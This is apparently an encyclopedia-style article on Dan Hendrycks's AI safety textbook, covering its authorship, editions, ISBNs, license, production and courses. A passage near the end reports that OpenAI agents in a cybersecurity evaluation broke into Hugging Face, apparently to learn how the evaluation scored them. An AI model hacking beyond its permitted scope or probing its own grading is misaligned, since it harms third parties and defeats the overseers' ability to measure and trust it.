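To judge who wrote the remaining chapters, we can only look at where Hendrycks had earlier work to build on. He had the least for the social science in the last part of the book, and 16 of the 27 contributors worked on its three chapters. If other people drafted large parts of the book, they most likely did so there. But a chapter may also have many contributors because its author consulted many experts, so the number of contributors alone doesn't show who drafted it.

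There is a reasonable case for a single author. Hendrycks had developed much of the framework over several years, and someone had to decide what to include and make eight chapters work together. He also accepts responsibility for the book, writing that all remaining errors are "of course, my own", so a reader who finds a mistake in the governance chapter knows whom to hold responsible. That would be less clear with 28 authors. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, also treats the book as Hendrycks's in his endorsement, recommending it even to people who disagree with "some of Hendrycks' arguments".

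Hendrycks could also have kept his name on the cover and named each chapter's contributors at its start. That would have been easy to do and fairer, particularly to Mazeika and Woodside. The credits are full and specific, but they come after nearly 500 pages of text, and a standard citation omits them. A student who cites the section on computing power will cite Hendrycks and may never learn that Heim worked on the chapter.

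The contributors seem to have said little publicly about the arrangement. Mehta's Longview biography describes the work as "contributing to and editing" the textbook "with Dan Hendrycks", which matches the acknowledgments and suggests no dispute over credit.

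## From free website to printed book and later versions

The Center for AI Safety released the textbook in the spring of 2024, at first only on the book's own website, where anyone could read it for free. The center also announced that Taylor & Francis would print the book later and that people had until May 31 to apply for an online course on it. The printed book came out about seven months after the online release.

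On November 1, 2024, Hendrycks uploaded the book to arXiv, where machine learning researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. He uploaded a revised version two weeks later. He used the opening of the book's introduction as the abstract, including the statement that readers don't need to have studied AI.

The German bookseller Schweitzer gives the hardback's publication date as December 31, 2024. That date may be nominal, because the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year released before the year ended, already described the book as published. An audiobook followed in January 2025 and a paperback in 2026.

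| Version | Date | Length | ISBN | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Spring 2024 | Eight chapters and seven appendices | 9781032798028 in its suggested citation | Free |
| arXiv copy | November 1, 2024; revised November 15 | 603 pages | None listed | Free |
| Hardback | December 31, 2024 | 544 pages | 9781032869926 | £82.99 |
| Open-access ebook | 2024 or 2025, depending on the catalog | Same page numbers as the printed book | 9781003530336 | Free |
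| Audiobook | January 20, 2025 | 16 hours 53 minutes | None listed | Free |
| Paperback | June 22, 2026 | 544 pages | 9781032917221 | €64.99 or $75.02 |

The hardback price comes from Backstory, a London bookshop. The paperback prices come from Agenda Bookshop and ThriftBooks, which both give the June 2026 date. The Japanese chain Kinokuniya lists copies in stock at an overseas wholesaler, so the paperback seems to have come out. The arXiv copy is about 60 pages longer than the printed book, perhaps because it includes the appendices that the printed book leaves out.

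### Two years and six ISBNs

The copyright page is dated 2025, although the hardback was on sale by the end of 2024. Publishers often put the next year's date on a book that comes out in December so that it doesn't look a year old within weeks. CRC Press presumably did so here.

Catalogs give different years for the book. Texas A&M University's library dates the ebook 2024, and the Directory of Open Access Books dates it 2025. Bookshare, an online library for people with reading disabilities, lists a 2025 copyright and December 31, 2024, as the day it added the book. On the website, Hendrycks asks readers to cite the book as a 2024 publication. All these dates refer to the first edition, so "Hendrycks 2024" and "Hendrycks 2025" are the same text. For a formal citation of the printed book, 2025 is safer because it matches the copyright page.

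The ISBN in the website's citation doesn't match any of the three listed on the copyright page of Hendrycks's book. Each format of a book needs its own ISBN, and those three are for the hardback, the paperback and the ebook. The number in the citation isn't a typing error, because it also appears lower down on the copyright page, in a link to supporting material on the publisher's site. Most likely the publisher assigned it to the project early on, and CAIS put it in the citation and never replaced it. Anyone ordering a copy will need the listed number for the format they want.

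The Directory of Open Access Books lists two more ISBNs. One, 9781040261163, is the file name of the free PDF. The other, 9781040261170, is the main ISBN in Bookshare's record and probably belongs to another ebook format.

### What the license allows

The open-access edition has a CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 license, a standard license written by the organization Creative Commons. Anyone who shares the book must credit its author (BY) and may not use it commercially (NC) or share an altered version (ND, for "no derivatives").

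A lecturer may therefore post the PDF on a course page or print a chapter for a class, but a company may not sell copies. People may translate the book or update its examples for their own use, but they need permission to share the result. The license doesn't cover material that Hendrycks took from other sources unless the material's credit line includes it in the license, so a lecturer who wants to reuse a single picture should check the caption first.

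Taylor & Francis lists the ebook by chapter, which suits a book that Hendrycks describes as "somewhat modular". A course on AI policy, for example, could assign the chapters on governance and collective action problems and skip the rest.

Neither the copyright page nor the Directory of Open Access Books names anyone who paid for open access. Academic publishers commonly charge the author, an employer or a funder a fee for it, because a free edition reduces their sales. CAIS or one of its donors seems most likely to have paid, since CAIS had been giving the text away from the start.

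### How CRC Press produced the pages

According to a note on the copyright page, CRC Press prepared the book from camera-ready copy "provided by the authors". The plural is probably standard wording, as the book has only one named author. With camera-ready copy, the author's side does most of the page design and typesetting that a publisher would ordinarily do, and the publisher prints the result largely as it is.

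The division of labor was probably a little less clear here. The copyright page also credits a company, KnowledgeWorks Global, with typesetting the book in Latin Modern, a typeface common in documents made with LaTeX. LaTeX is a system popular among scientists in which the writer types formatting commands along with the text. Perhaps Hendrycks's side supplied LaTeX files and the company adjusted them to the publisher's page size and style.

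LaTeX would also explain the stray label "ho2023international" in the governance reading list. LaTeX writers give each source a short key, often made up of the first author's surname, the year and a word from the title. When the key is inside a citation command, the software replaces it with a number and adds the source to the bibliography. Without the command, it prints the key as ordinary text. A typesetter working from a plain manuscript would have been more likely to notice the label. Camera-ready production saves time and protects formulas from copying errors, but it gives the publisher fewer chances to catch mistakes like this one, or the cross-reference in chapter 4 to a chapter that doesn't exist.

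### What the website adds

Besides teaching materials such as videos and quizzes, the website has appendices A to G. Appendices A and B, on normative ethics and utility functions, support the chapter on which values to give AI systems, and Appendix C, on reinforcement learning, extends the chapter on how AI works. Appendix D, on long-tailed and thin-tailed distributions, accompanies the discussion of rare disasters in chapter 4. The last three continue chapter 7 and cover evolutionary game theory, further mechanisms of cooperation and the causes of conflict within a system. This material probably stayed online because chapter 7 was already the longest.

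The website and the printed book have the same eight chapters in the same order, but their section numbers don't always match. On the website, the opening of chapter 4 counts as section 4.1, but the printed book starts numbering after it. Section 4.3 therefore covers safe design principles in the printed book and nines of reliability on the website. The numbers agree again from 4.7 onward because the printed book has an extra numbered section, on how organizations drift into failure, that isn't listed in the website's contents. Teachers who assign readings by number can avoid confusion by naming the version.

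There is also some evidence that the text was revised between the launch and the printed edition. CAIS partly adapted its launch post from the book's preface, which became the introduction in print. In the post, the "strategic variables" of AI governance include how fast AI systems evolve, but the printed introduction mentions only how widely people can access them. The printed version also adds nation-states to the parties whose competing interests make coordination hard. These changes are small, and CAIS may have made some of them when adapting the preface for the post.

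On the website, Hendrycks lists three introductory and four advanced resources for chapter 2. The introductory ones are an illustrated lesson on neural networks by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, a talk on language models by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and charts of trends in machine learning. The advanced ones include the 2010 third edition of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, although a fourth edition came out in 2020.

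### The audiobook

A synthetic voice called "Maxwell G" reads the audiobook, which the podcast and radio service TuneIn divides into a track for nearly every subsection. The track introducing the disaster risk equation lasts 25 seconds, while the one on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, lasts almost 31 minutes. Audio suits the scenarios in chapter 1 better than the formulas in chapter 4 or the payoff tables in chapter 7, but listeners, like readers, can follow the main points without the formulas.

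The audiobook's track titles may also come from an earlier version of the text. Three printed headings have "DL" or "ML" where the audiobook has "Deep Learning" or "Machine Learning", although both versions keep "ML" in the heading of section 3.2.1. Someone might have spelled out those three abbreviations for listeners, but that would not explain why one heading has "Towards" in the audiobook and "Toward" in print. CAIS may have made the recording from a manuscript that CRC Press had not yet edited. If so, the unexplained "DL" that puzzles beginners in the printed chapter 1 was a late change.

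### The online course

The first course on the textbook started in July 2024. It was free, took about five hours a week and included facilitator-led small-group discussions. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported 240 participants. The older machine learning course had attracted about 100 in two rounds the year before, so dropping the technical prerequisites probably widened the audience, although CAIS was also better known by then.

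By June 27, 2025, CAIS had taught more than 500 students in the virtual course, according to its program manager, Connor Smith (2025). He gave the figure in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message recommending the book to a discussion group on AI ethics. More than 260 people must therefore have joined after the first round, in a spring 2025 cohort and perhaps also in a summer one that had started four days earlier. Neither number shows how many finished. This matters because the course is free and ends with a long project, and CAIS's 2022 summer program lost more than a third of its students even though it paid a stipend.

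CAIS also looked for students outside computer science. Anders Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited members of the European Political Science Association to the summer course, which ran from June 23 to September 14. In October, Edson invited them to another round, from November 3, 2025, to February 1, 2026. Both emails describe Hendrycks as an adviser to the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. The biography in the printed book mentions that he advised the UK government but not that he advised any company. Readers of the book's chapter on governing AI companies might want to know about those roles.

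The projects, like the students, were varied. CAIS's picks for the best of spring 2025 included one on helping insiders at AI companies make AI safer and one on whether China will centralize its computing power. The course did not require technical knowledge, but some students evidently had it. One of the summer winners was a method for detecting when an attacker has hijacked a group of cooperating AI agents.

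### Endorsements and use in teaching

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, endorsed the book along with David Krueger and Boaz Barak. Bengio praised its "clear-eyed account of the coordination problems" that societies need to solve. Barak qualified his endorsement the most, which makes it the most informative. He called the book the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI poses catastrophic risks, and recommended it even to readers who disagree with parts of it, "if only for the unique coverage" of technical and social questions together.

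Endorsements are weak evidence of a textbook's quality, because publishers print them to sell books. A teacher's decision to build a course around the textbook is stronger evidence. At the University of Freiburg in Germany, the computer scientists Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan built a seminar around it in the winter of 2025–26. After an introductory lecture and one on how to give a scientific talk, they scheduled a session of presentations and discussion for each of the eight chapters, from catastrophic risks in November to governance in February. More students wanted to take part than the seminar could hold, which shows demand for the subject but not necessarily for Hendrycks's treatment of it. The organizers, however, chose his book when others were available.

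AISIG, a student-run group in the Dutch city of Groningen, adopted the CAIS course in 2024–25 after two years of teaching AI Safety Fundamentals, which grew out of Richard Ngo's course. On its *Courses* page, AISIG attributes the switch to the new course's broader scope. The course covers malicious use, accidents during development and people's growing dependence on AI, as well as the problem of controlling AI systems. AISIG split its students into a technical cohort, with extra sessions on subjects such as complex systems and attacks on models, and a governance cohort, with more case studies. It runs the course independently of the University of Groningen, so this does not count as a university adopting the book.

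### Dated examples and the Coursera course

Some of the book's examples quickly became dated. In section 1.2.2, Hendrycks describes ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Hendrycks treats it as only a warning, partly because it could not hack computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation scored them.

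The passage about ChaosGPT now understates what AI agents can do, but the break-in does not undermine the chapter. If anything, Hendrycks could use it as a better example, though in a different section. ChaosGPT illustrates malicious use because a person told it to cause harm. The OpenAI agents sought information about their scores without any such order, which is closer to what Hendrycks calls rogue AI.

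AI governance has also changed since the book was written. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that on September 29, 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on AI safety. The chapters on game theory, safety engineering and complex systems should stay current longer. Hendrycks hoped that readers could apply the frameworks in them to risks that did not exist when he was writing.

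Teachers can add newer examples in class, but the license does not allow them to circulate an updated version of the book. Hendrycks holds the copyright, so the license does not restrict him in the same way. In the same newsletter, dated October 13, 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks announced a new, free introduction to AI safety on Coursera. Coursera generally lets people start when they like, so the new course can probably reach many more people than cohorts that need facilitators and an application deadline.
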